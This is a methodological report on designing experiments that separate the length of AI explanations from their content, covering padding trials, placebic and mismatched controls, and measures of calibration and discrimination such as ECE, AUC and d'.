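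Nobody seems to have validated double rewriting with human readers, and the second assumption could fail for them, for example because confidence can't rise above 100%. The basic idea is still cheap to adopt, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Researchers should compare the claims in the two rewrites, since those are the texts that readers will see. They could measure the effect of the rewriting itself by showing the original to a third group. Goldberg and colleagues rewrote only the long reviews, so their trial doesn't measure this effect, though most of the original sentences in the printed examples are almost unchanged.

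Explanations of wrong answers need extra care because a model asked to pad them might correct or soften the mistake. Reber and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4o, which often answered questions it was asked to rewrite. Such corrections would affect only wrong answers, so they would distort the comparison that matters most for knowing whether padding misleads people.

### What else changes when a text gets longer

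Even padding that adds no new claims can affect confidence through something other than length, most obviously repetition. The 43-word padded version above states the shared velocity twice, and readers who see a claim twice may remember it better or find it more convincing. To test this, researchers can write one version that only repeats claims and another of the same length that only adds filler, such as restated questions and announcements. If both raise confidence equally, length is a plausible cause. If only the repetitive version raises it, repetition is probably the cause.

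Padding can raise or lower fluency, making dense prose easier to read or good prose tedious. Before the main study, a separate group of readers can rate how easily each version reads, and researchers can revise pairs whose ratings differ. Correcting for differences in fluency afterwards is much harder. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), answers adapted to the user's situation were 21 words longer than the others. Adding length and readability to the statistical model couldn't isolate the effect of the adaptation, because the adaptation had changed both.

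Researchers need a rule to keep the tone from changing when they pad an explanation. Phrases like "it is important to note" sound authoritative, and "in my opinion" sounds modest. Researchers can avoid both and use the same number of first-person phrases and expressions of certainty in the short and padded versions.

The simplest way to keep formatting the same is to show both versions as plain text, without headings, bold type or bullet points, and to keep the answer in a fixed place so that readers of the long version don't have to scroll back to it. The longer text will still fill more of the screen. To test whether that persuades people, researchers can show a third group the short text in a narrow column, so that it takes up as many lines as the padded one.

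Longer texts also take longer to read. At 240 words a minute, the median short explanation in the study by Steyvers and colleagues (34 words) takes about 9 seconds, and the median long one (115 words) about 29. A reader could spend those 20 extra seconds thinking about the question, and that might raise their confidence. Researchers can give everyone the same minimum time to think by hiding the rating scale for the same period in both groups, long enough for slow readers to finish the padded text. They should also log how long each reader keeps the explanation on the screen. If confidence rises even among people who spent five seconds on 115 words, reading the whole text can hardly be the cause. This evidence is only suggestive, since people who skim may differ from people who don't.

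Chatbots usually display an answer as they generate it, so a longer explanation takes longer to appear, and people may interpret the delay as a sign of careful thought. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of delay at the start of a response. The study randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Each person used it for three tasks, which involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice.

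People who waited 2 seconds rated the responses as less thoughtful (5.76 on a 7-point scale) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the responses as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while about 45% said it made little or no difference to them. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups.

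Participants in all three groups wrote their own prompts to GPT-4o, so they didn't see identical answers. Random assignment should make the responses similar on average, but this controls the text less tightly than showing everyone the same answers. Tan and colleagues also excluded 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than assigned. That margin is 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group and 4 seconds in the 20-second group, so a slow connection was more likely to exclude someone from the 2-second group.

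These results suggest a modest risk for a padding study. Text in the experiment appeared at 25 tokens per second after the initial delay. At that speed, a 34-word explanation takes about 2 seconds to appear and a 115-word one about 6, assuming four tokens for every three words. This 4-second difference is smaller than the delays that Tan and colleagues compared, and it occurs while the text is appearing rather than before. Researchers can still remove it without weakening the study by preparing the explanations in advance and showing each one all at once, after the same short delay. The exception is a study of how people respond to a real product, where the slow appearance of a long answer is part of what users experience.

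### A padding trial for AI explanations

A limited search of recent preprints found no trial that padded AI explanations of both right and wrong answers and measured how much people believed those answers. Among the closest experiments, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied how detailed an AI's responses were, but the more detailed responses also differed in content, including how many sources they cited. The AI was always right in the paper's fact-checking task, so that task can't show whether detail makes people believe false answers.

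*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding next. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding, even after accounting for length. The study did not assign lengths at random, so students with harder problems may have received longer responses. The paper calls for experiments that vary length and elaboration separately.

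Such a trial should pad explanations of right and wrong answers in the same way. If readers use length as a cue, padding should raise their confidence in both. *One Bias After Another* shows why it helps to vary length and correctness separately, though it tests reward models rather than human readers and its long versions contain extra explanation. On school mathematics problems, DeBERTa, an older model, preferred the right solution 84% of the time when that solution was verbose, but only 50% of the time when it was concise. Four newer models did better when the right solution was the concise one. An experiment that lengthened only right answers would have overstated DeBERTa's ability to judge mathematics.

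A padding trial could choose its questions the way *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did. That study gave every participant four fixed questions and four from a larger pool, two of which the AI had answered correctly and two incorrectly. The fixed questions allow precise comparisons within an item, and the others show whether the result holds beyond a few hand-picked examples.

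Studies should also include some explanations that lack an important claim. Human readers who show no effect of padding may be ignoring length, or they may be ignoring the explanations altogether. The second possibility becomes much less likely if their confidence falls when a key reason is missing. *Judging the Judges* ran a similar check on its model judges by including pairs in which one response was cut short, so that the longer one was better. Three of the models preferred elaborated responses on balance in other pairs, but they also picked the complete response over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. This suggests that they were responding to length or elaboration but not choosing carelessly.

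When an answer is wrong, different kinds of padding could have opposite effects. Repeating a false step gives readers another chance to notice it, while surrounding it with filler may hide it. A padded version that mixes the two, as the peer reviews did, could produce an average effect near zero even though each kind changes readers' confidence.

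## Keeping the length and changing the substance

A study can also keep an explanation's length fixed and remove or change what it says, the reverse of a padding trial, which keeps the claims and adds words. Suppose readers of an empty explanation end up more confident than readers who saw only the answer, and about as confident as readers of a real explanation of the same length. Then the form of an explanation is enough to raise confidence, at least for those readers and questions. The study needs all three groups. Without the answer-only group, equal confidence in the other two could mean that neither text had any effect.

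Researchers can change the substance in several ways. These versions start from the ten-word cart explanation used earlier for padding, and all of them have ten words:

| Version | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The carts stick together, so they share a final velocity. | None |
| Placebic | Velocity is correct because it is the quantity that matches. | Removes the reason and restates the answer |
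| Weakened | The carts both move, so they share a final velocity. | Replaces the reason with a bad one |
| Mismatched | The poles repel each other, so the magnets move apart. | Swaps in the explanation of another question |

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but no explanatory information, so a careful reader would learn nothing from it. The weakened version could make the same reader doubt the AI, because two moving carts can have different velocities. The mismatched version could do the same, because the question has nothing to do with magnets.

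### An empty reason at the photocopier

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), which reports an experiment on 120 adults who were about to use a university photocopier. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go ahead of each person, saying, for example, "Excuse me, I have 5 pages. May I use the xerox machine?" Some people heard only this request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a photocopier, or "because I'm in a rush". The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

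| Favor | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 agreed | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The two reasons have six and five words, so comparing them changes the content while keeping the length nearly fixed. For small favors, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. For big favors, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The real reason seemed to help, but that difference fell short of the usual standard of significance. Langer and colleagues concluded that people habitually agree to requests that come with a reason, until the favor is big enough to make them think.

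The sample is small for such a conclusion. Nine of the 15 people who heard no reason agreed to a small favor, compared with 14 of the 15 who heard an empty reason. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, puts this difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, and notes that the researchers could have made many other comparisons. Across all favors, the empty reason raised agreement by only 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work for small favors but not for big ones depends on the difference between the two effects, which Gelman estimates at 33 points with a standard error of 19, so chance could plausibly explain it.

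Over the whole experiment, 50% agreed after the empty reason and 62.5% after the real one. Popular accounts often leave out the big favors and say that an empty reason works as well as a real one.

The best-known attempt to repeat the photocopier experiment, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), failed. It used the same set-up with other reasons, and fewer people agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". These reasons are about equally long, so people must have paid some attention to what they meant. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result either. But Folkes changed the conditions and the wording, so this was only a partial replication. Gelman searched for exact replications and didn't find any. Langer and colleagues replied to Folkes that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes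 not. That fits both sets of results, but it predicts little unless someone specifies in advance when people will be mindful.

### Placebic explanations in a nutrition app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones and ten saw real ones. One placebic explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The corresponding real explanation was that the algorithm would work out calorie and nutrient needs and use them to make a plan.

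The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the instructions said that the mother liked salad least. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other two groups did. Trust ratings were also mostly higher with either kind of explanation than with none. Eiband and colleagues did not test their results for significance because the groups were so small, and they conclude only that placebic explanations "may" produce similar levels of trust.

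Ten people per group are too few to show that placebic and real explanations persuade people equally, though they are enough to try out the materials and suggest that an effect is worth a larger study. Four out of ten in both groups is compatible with a true difference of nearly 40 percentage points in either direction. One of the ratings may reflect a difference, since six of the ten people who saw real explanations strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with three who saw placebic ones and none who saw no explanation. All 30 participants also had an IT background, so they may have known more about algorithms than most users.

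The texts had problems that a larger sample would not have fixed. In English translation, the placebic sentence quoted above has 11 words and its real counterpart has 28, so they differ in length as well as content. Another placebic text told people they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm". The promise of the best result is supporting content, even though the rest of the sentence is empty. All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the form of an explanation.

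### Explanations written for a different case

Instead of writing empty texts, researchers can shuffle the real explanations so that each case gets one written for another case. Because the texts themselves don't change, shuffling preserves their vocabulary, their formatting and the distribution of their lengths.

The shuffle must not leave any explanation with its own case. About 37% of random shuffles meet this condition (mathematicians call them derangements), so a program can keep reshuffling until it finds one.

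Swapping explanations between cases can still change the length within a case, for example from 40 words to 90. Researchers can limit this by swapping only explanations of similar length. They should also swap explanations of right answers only with each other, and likewise for wrong answers. Otherwise, if wrong answers originally had longer explanations, the shuffle would weaken the real link between length and correctness as well as removing the content.

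*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used shuffled explanations, with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as readers instead of people. A statistical model had forecast a French household's electricity use for 60 separate weeks, and the same two language models had written the explanations, with a limit of 200 words. The judges saw each forecast, the data behind it, how much each input had raised or lowered it, and the forecasting model's typical error. They estimated whether the forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

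| Explanation | Judgments | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Mismatched | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. The averages are consistent with this, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Real explanations clearly raised confidence compared with none (p = .0015). The difference between mismatched explanations and none was borderline (p = .051), and the difference between real and mismatched explanations was not significant (p = .12). The mismatched explanations may therefore have had all, part or none of the effect of the real ones. In another experiment in the same paper, adding real explanations to these data did not significantly raise confidence (3.81 to 3.92, p = .62).

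The two judges' confidence also changed in different ways. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence was 3.62 with no explanation, 3.90 with a real one and 3.71 with a mismatched one, so most of the rise seems to have depended on the right content. GPT-4o's average was 4.00 both with no explanation and with a real one, and 4.09 with a mismatched one. The judges gave the top rating of 5 in 15 of the 240 judgments with mismatched explanations, but in only two with real ones. Only two of those 15 were correct. Mismatched explanations may therefore have worked differently from real ones, even though the averages are close.

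The accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether the judges used the content. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always gave that answer would have scored 0.483, slightly above the judges' accuracy in any condition. If the real explanations contained little that helped with the task, replacing them with mismatched ones could hardly lower accuracy. The paper's check on whether judges were equally accurate with real and mismatched explanations was also inconclusive.

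The study is useful as a demonstration of the method and as evidence about these two models, but it doesn't measure human confidence. The models rated their confidence in their own judgment of the forecast's error, not in the forecast itself, so a model that was sure a forecast was far off would give a high rating.

### Explanations that satisfy without teaching

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with useful ones in a chess lesson. People recruited online solved up to ten practice puzzles with an AI assistant and then up to five test puzzles without it. When they chose a wrong move in practice, the assistant recommended the right one. One group received no explanations, and another received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous" (six words). A third received what the paper calls actionable explanations,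 such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (nine words), meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once.

Test scores were higher when puzzles were solved quickly and in few moves. They averaged 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.102 after placebic ones and 0.110 after none. The difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant (p = .024), but the analysis excluded 44% of the test attempts because they were unfinished, slow or full of mistakes. The three groups' ratings of satisfaction and of the assistant's explanatory power did not differ significantly.

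The content therefore seems to have helped people play better without making them more satisfied. But placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the study doesn't show that the form of an explanation is enough to satisfy people. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the messages may have annoyed people, since the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared.

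The same researchers repeated the comparison with 189 people and a different task, choosing the best age to start claiming US retirement benefits. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) prints some of the explanations side by side. For one case, the 14-word placebic version is "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The 16-word actionable version says that the person has a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. In another pair, the placebic version is longer, with 33 words against 19.

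In the test, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. People were about equally satisfied with the assistant after both kinds of explanation. Again, people who saw placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the practice section than people who saw none.

In both studies, people learned the right answer along with the explanation, so they never had to decide whether to believe the AI. Other experiments come closer to testing this, but their results differ. Shymanski and colleagues cite Liu, who found that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not when they thought a machine produced them. They also cite Pias and colleagues, who found that placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier.

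### Crossing amount with quality

A factorial design uses every combination of two or more features, which shows whether the effect of one depends on another. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, provide the classic example for persuasion. In one experiment, students read either three or nine arguments for a proposal, all strong or all weak. The proposal mattered personally to only some of the students. The number of arguments affected the less involved students more, while the quality of the arguments affected the more involved students more.

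In their other experiment, students read three strong arguments, three weak ones or all six. For the more involved students, all six were no more persuasive than the three strong ones. The less involved students agreed more with the proposal after reading all six than after reading either set of three. If they were weighing each argument, it is hard to explain why adding weak arguments to strong ones increased their agreement.

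Some invented figures show how such a design separates a cue from weighed evidence. The middle columns give average human confidence, in percent, after an AI explanation with three or nine arguments:

| Readers | 3 weak | 9 weak | 3 strong | 9 strong | Effect of number | Effect of strength | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use number as a cue | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Weigh the arguments | 56 | 50 | 66 | 76 | 2 | 18 | 16 |
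| Half of each | 58 | 60 | 63 | 73 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

The main effect of number is the average gain from having nine arguments instead of three. The main effect of strength is the average gain from having strong arguments instead of weak ones. The interaction is the gain from having nine arguments instead of three when the arguments are strong, minus the same gain when they are weak.

Readers who use the number of arguments as a cue become more confident whatever the arguments say, so there is a main effect of number and no interaction between number and strength. Readers who weigh the arguments gain confidence when strong ones are added but lose it when weak ones are added, which produces a large interaction. In the mixed group, extra weak arguments seem to have almost no effect, because the half who rely on number gain ten points and the half who weigh the arguments lose six. Researchers could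 look for such subgroups by offering a randomly selected set of readers a bonus for accurate judgments, which should make them more involved.

A main effect of number does not prove that readers use length as a cue, though, because nine arguments also contain more supporting content than three. A careful reader might think even a weak argument adds a little support, and so be more confident after nine arguments than after three in both columns.

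To isolate length, researchers can keep the number of arguments fixed and vary padding and argument strength independently. Each explanation, strong or weak, then has a short version and a padded version that make the same claims. As in a padding trial, a main effect of length would come from the extra words. An interaction would show that padding affects how people judge the arguments. For example, padding might raise confidence only when the explanation is weak, because the filler hides its flaws.

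In a design with four equal groups, detecting an interaction takes four times as many readers as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. The photocopier study had too few people even for its simple comparisons.

### When the control text goes wrong

Readers may notice that a nonsense explanation doesn't fit the question. Suppose 70% of readers miss the mismatch and gain six points of confidence, while the other 30% notice it and lose 14. The average doesn't change, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the form of an explanation has no effect. Asking readers at the end whether the explanation fitted the question can reveal these opposing effects. But researchers shouldn't exclude everyone who noticed. Readers of the real explanations had no mismatch to notice, so the exclusion would remove careful readers from only one group.

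Mismatched texts can also contradict the case they are attached to. The sample explanation in Lukassen and colleagues' paper begins with why the forecast is 175.44, so its first line would give the wrong number for another week. For multiple-choice questions, a swapped explanation may support a different answer or be about another subject. If confidence falls, readers may have taken the contradiction as a sign that the AI was unreliable. A fall therefore shows that they read the text, but it doesn't rule out an effect of form.

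Swapping explanations between similar cases avoids the most obvious contradictions but leaves more of the text true. The same sample also includes the forecasting model's typical error and the sentence "You can reasonably trust the prediction", which would fit any other forecast equally well. A mismatched explanation can therefore contain both reasons for doubt and supporting content, and its average effect combines the two. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading and false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline and distinguish them from placebic ones.

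Placebic texts avoid contradictions, but they still need to be checked claim by claim, like any matched pair. "Produces the most benefits" and "will reach the best result" both praise the recommendation, and readers who saw only the answer never got that praise. One remedy is to include the same endorsement in the answer shown to the no-explanation group. Another is to use one template for right and wrong answers, so that its wording can't reveal which is which. For example, "Velocity is correct because it is the quantity that matches" works equally well with "linear momentum" in place of "velocity".

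Even a perfect placebic control tests only whether having an explanation raises confidence. Testing whether a longer explanation raises it more requires placebic explanations of at least two lengths, say 30 and 110 words, alongside real ones of the same lengths. If confidence rises equally from the short to the long version for both the placebic and the real explanations, the extra words are the more likely cause. If it rises only for the real explanations, the extra content probably matters more. The long placebic version will be hard to write, because 110 words that keep restating an answer soon look absurd. A pilot study can show how long the text can get before most readers notice the repetition.

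## Measuring confidence apart from the ability to tell right from wrong

Trials of padding or placebic text usually compare average confidence, but an average can't show whether readers got better or worse at judging the answers. Suppose an AI is right half the time, and readers of its short explanations are 65% confident on average. With long explanations the average rises to 75%. Very different changes could produce that rise:

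| Explanations | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Long, and readers gain insight | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Long, and readers believe everything more | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Long, and readers are misled | 70% | 80% | 75% |

A study therefore needs one measure of how confident readers are overall and another of how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists who study what people know about their own knowledge make the same distinction. For example, *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* distinguishes calibration, or whether overall confidence matches performance, from sensitivity, which this report calls discrimination.

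### Comparing confidence with accuracy

The simplest measure of the overall level is a subtraction:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

With short explanations, overconfidence is 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15. With any of the three kinds of long explanation it is 0.25, so this measure can't distinguish among the three kinds either. Its sign does show the direction of the error, since a negative result means readers are underconfident.

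How overconfident readers appear depends on which questions the researchers chose. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they started with, but on only 63% of the 336 they showed to participants. A reader with an average confidence of 75% would be 12 points overconfident on the smaller set and 10 points underconfident on the larger one. Comparing readers' confidence after long and short explanations of the same answers avoids this problem, because accuracy is the same in both conditions and cancels out.

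Expected calibration error (ECE) looks more closely. It groups ratings into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of ratings in the bin × |average confidence in the bin − share of right answers in the bin|)

For example, a reader might give five right answers ratings of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and five wrong ones 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The averages are again 70% and 60%. With one bin for each rating, ECE is 0.17, slightly more than the overconfidence of 0.15. They differ because the only answer rated 90% was right, which makes that bin underconfident by ten points. This gap adds to ECE but offsets the other gaps in the overconfidence figure. If a longer explanation raises every rating by ten points, both measures become 0.25.

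As Steyvers and colleagues point out, the vertical bars in the formula remove the direction of each gap. This can completely hide a length effect. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time, and padding raises every reader's confidence in every answer from 50% to 70%. ECE is 0.10 before and after. If padding instead raised confidence from 40% to 60%, ECE would fall from 0.20 to zero, which would look like an improvement even though readers had learned nothing about which answers were right.

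Steyvers and colleagues also report an overconfidence error, which counts only the overconfident bins and multiplies each gap by the bin's average confidence. This restores the direction of the error but makes the number harder to interpret. In the ten-rating example it rises from 0.104 to 0.185, which doesn't correspond to any number of percentage points. The plain subtraction is easier to read, and researchers can report it alongside ECE.

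ECE also doesn't measure discrimination. If the AI is right half the time and a reader rates every answer as 50% likely to be right, ECE is zero, but the ratings don't help identify mistakes. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, criticizes ECE for this as a measure of language models' own confidence. At one setting, the Llama model he tested had a lower ECE than the Mistral model (0.089 against 0.112), but Mistral was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

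Small samples inflate ECE. In a bin of four answers that each have a 50% chance of being right, a perfectly calibrated reader would still show an average gap of about 0.19 between confidence and accuracy, just by chance. Steyvers and colleagues had 40 ratings per person, so they calculated ECE for whole groups. Pooling ratings this way can hide miscalibration, because overconfident readers can offset underconfident ones in the same bin. When two conditions have different numbers of ratings, some of the difference in their ECE may come from sample size.

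### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

AUC measures discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and checking which got the higher rating:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The ten ratings above form 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 15 pairs, the lower rating in six and the same rating in four. Ties count as half, so AUC is 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68. Adding ten points to every rating raises overconfidence from 0.15 to 0.25 but leaves AUC at 0.68, because none of these comparisons change.

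The same holds for any change that keeps the ratings in the same order, even if it changes the gaps between them. This makes AUC useful alongside a measure of overall confidence, but it also means that AUC ignores how large the differences are. A reader who gives every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98% has a perfect AUC of 1, but would probably act on all of the answers.

AUC doesn't depend on the share of right answers either, as *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* notes. A study in which half the answers are wrong can therefore estimate discrimination for a product that is wrong less often, provided that the mistakes are equally hard to spot. That may not hold if researchers select questions on which the AI was unsure, because its mistakes on them may be harder or easier to notice than the ones users normally meet.

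The question put to readers also matters. Some studies ask people to make their own choice and then rate their confidence in it. *The future of metacognition research* warns that AUC calculated from these ratings depends on how well people do the task. An explanation that helps them choose better could therefore change AUC without changing how well they judge their choices. Asking for the probability that the AI is right avoids this problem, because the AI gives the same right and wrong answers in both conditions.

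### Ties and ceilings

Published formulas for AUC differ in how they treat ties. The CAGI paper gives them half credit, as above. Steyvers and colleagues' printed formula counts only pairs in which the right answer got strictly higher confidence, so a tie scores zero. By that formula, the ten ratings have an AUC of 0.60 instead of 0.68, and a reader who gave every answer the same rating would score 0 instead of 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, which fits their formula only when there are no ties. The formula may be shorthand, since common software gives ties half credit, so anyone reusing their public data should check how the code handles ties.

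Half credit doesn't solve every problem, because a ceiling can create ties. Suppose a much longer explanation would add 30 points to each of the ten ratings, but the scale stops at 100%:

| Change | Ratings of right answers | Ratings of wrong answers | Overconfidence | AUC, ties count half | AUC, ties count zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
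| +10 points | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| +30 points, up to 100 | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 70, 80, 90, 100, 100 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

AUC falls to 0.64, although the reader is no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because three right answers and two wrong ones now share the top rating and the scale can't show the differences between them. If ties count as zero, the same reader appears to do worse than chance.

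The two AUC values alone don't establish that the long explanation misled people, because a ceiling on the ratings could also account for the difference. To test this, a researcher can add enough points to the short version's ratings to match the long version's average, cap the results at 100%, and recalculate AUC. If the result is close to the long version's AUC, the ceiling is enough to explain the difference. A pilot study can prevent much of this problem by finding answers that readers of the short version don't already rate near the top of the scale.

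Coarse scales produce ties at every level of confidence. On a scale with five options, a reader's confidence in a wrong answer can rise from "fairly sure" to slightly less than "very sure" without changing the rating. A slider from 0% to 100% can record smaller changes, though many people will still round to 50, 75 or 100.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Many studies measure reliance, recording only a yes or no for each response. Suppose readers of short explanations accept 80% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while readers of long explanations accept 90% and 76%. The gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 20 points to 14, but this can happen even if long explanations don't make people less discerning.

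Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of being right. The reader accepts an answer when that impression exceeds a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong answers make a stronger impression than some right ones. A reader may therefore accept more wrong answers because right and wrong ones have become harder to tell apart, or because the threshold has dropped.

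Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the theory to people who receive advice from an AI. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Two formulas turn these rates into separate measures of discrimination and of the response criterion:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

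Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d' of 0 means people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means they accept answers readily, and a positive c means they tend to reject them.

| Explanations | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Raw difference | d' | c |
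|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Long | 90% | 76% | 14 points | 0.58 | −0.99 |

Discrimination has hardly changed, but readers have lowered their criterion and now accept more right and wrong answers. The raw difference shrinks because readers already accepted most right answers, so the lower criterion adds fewer right answers than wrong ones. The raw difference can also mislead in the other direction. If acceptance rises from 60% to 90% for right answers and from 40% to 70% for wrong ones, the raw difference stays at 20 points while d' rises from 0.51 to 0.76.

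The share of correct decisions can't replace d' either. If the AI is right half the time, the readers in the table correctly accept or reject 60% of answers with short explanations and 57% with long ones. If it is right 80% of the time, those figures are 72% and 77%. The readers are equally discerning with short and long explanations, but they accept more answers with long ones, which raises the share of correct decisions only when most answers are right.

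The same problem arose in research on logical reasoning. People accept an argument more readily if they find its conclusion believable. Many studies compared acceptance rates and concluded that believability changes how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* describes how Dube and colleagues also collected confidence ratings, and found that believability changed people's readiness to accept an argument but not their ability to tell the two apart.

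*The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* uses simple algebra to show how one common comparison goes wrong, and the same algebra applies to length. A researcher might compare how often readers judge correctly when right answers have long explanations and wrong answers have short ones with how often they do so when the lengths are reversed. The acceptance rates above give 65% and 52%. This 13-point difference is exactly the difference in average acceptance between long explanations (83%) and short ones (70%). It reflects the effect of length on reliance, and would be just as large if readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had not changed.

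### What d' takes for granted

The claim that only the criterion moved depends on an assumption that a single pair of acceptance rates can't test. The formula for d' requires impressions of right and wrong answers to vary equally around their averages. If they don't, a different measure applies:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of impressions for wrong answers divided by the spread for right ones. (Cacioli defines s in the same way but prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), which fits the inverse ratio.) When explanations get longer, discrimination in the example rises from 0.71 to 0.79 if s is 0.8, a typical value in studies of human memory, but falls from 0.46 to 0.35 if s is 1.25. The same four acceptance rates can therefore mean that discrimination improved, stayed the same or got worse, depending on s.

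Confidence ratings can show whether longer explanations change people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) or only how readily they accept answers. Researchers treat each point on the scale as a threshold and calculate the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers rated at least 50%, at least 60% and so on. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures discrimination. If the points for long and short explanations fall on the same curve, discrimination is the same, and the points for long explanations will lie closer to the corner where people accept everything. *Re-examining the bad news game* used this method to test a game meant to help people recognize fake news. It used AUC to measure discrimination and the position of the points to assess how readily players believed headlines in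 general.

AUC is often recommended because, as Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition*, it doesn't require assuming normal curves. This advantage disappears when the scale has only two options, because AUC then equals one half plus half the raw difference in acceptance. In the example, it falls from 0.60 to 0.57 and so has the same error that d' was meant to correct. Studies of reliance should therefore also collect confidence ratings on a fine scale, preferably before the reader decides whether to accept the answer.

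d' cannot be calculated directly for readers who accept every answer, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. If there are unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, this correction can produce a nonzero d' for a reader who did not distinguish between them. For example, a reader who accepts all 14 right answers and all 6 wrong ones gets corrected rates of 96.7% and 92.9%, and a d' of 0.37. Showing each reader equal numbers of right and wrong answers prevents this.

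Averaging acceptance rates across people before calculating d' causes the opposite error. Suppose two readers both have a d' of 1. One is trusting and accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones. The other is wary and accepts 31% and 7%. Their average rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d' of only about 0.62. It is better to calculate d' for each reader and then average, or to fit a statistical model that gives each reader their own criterion.

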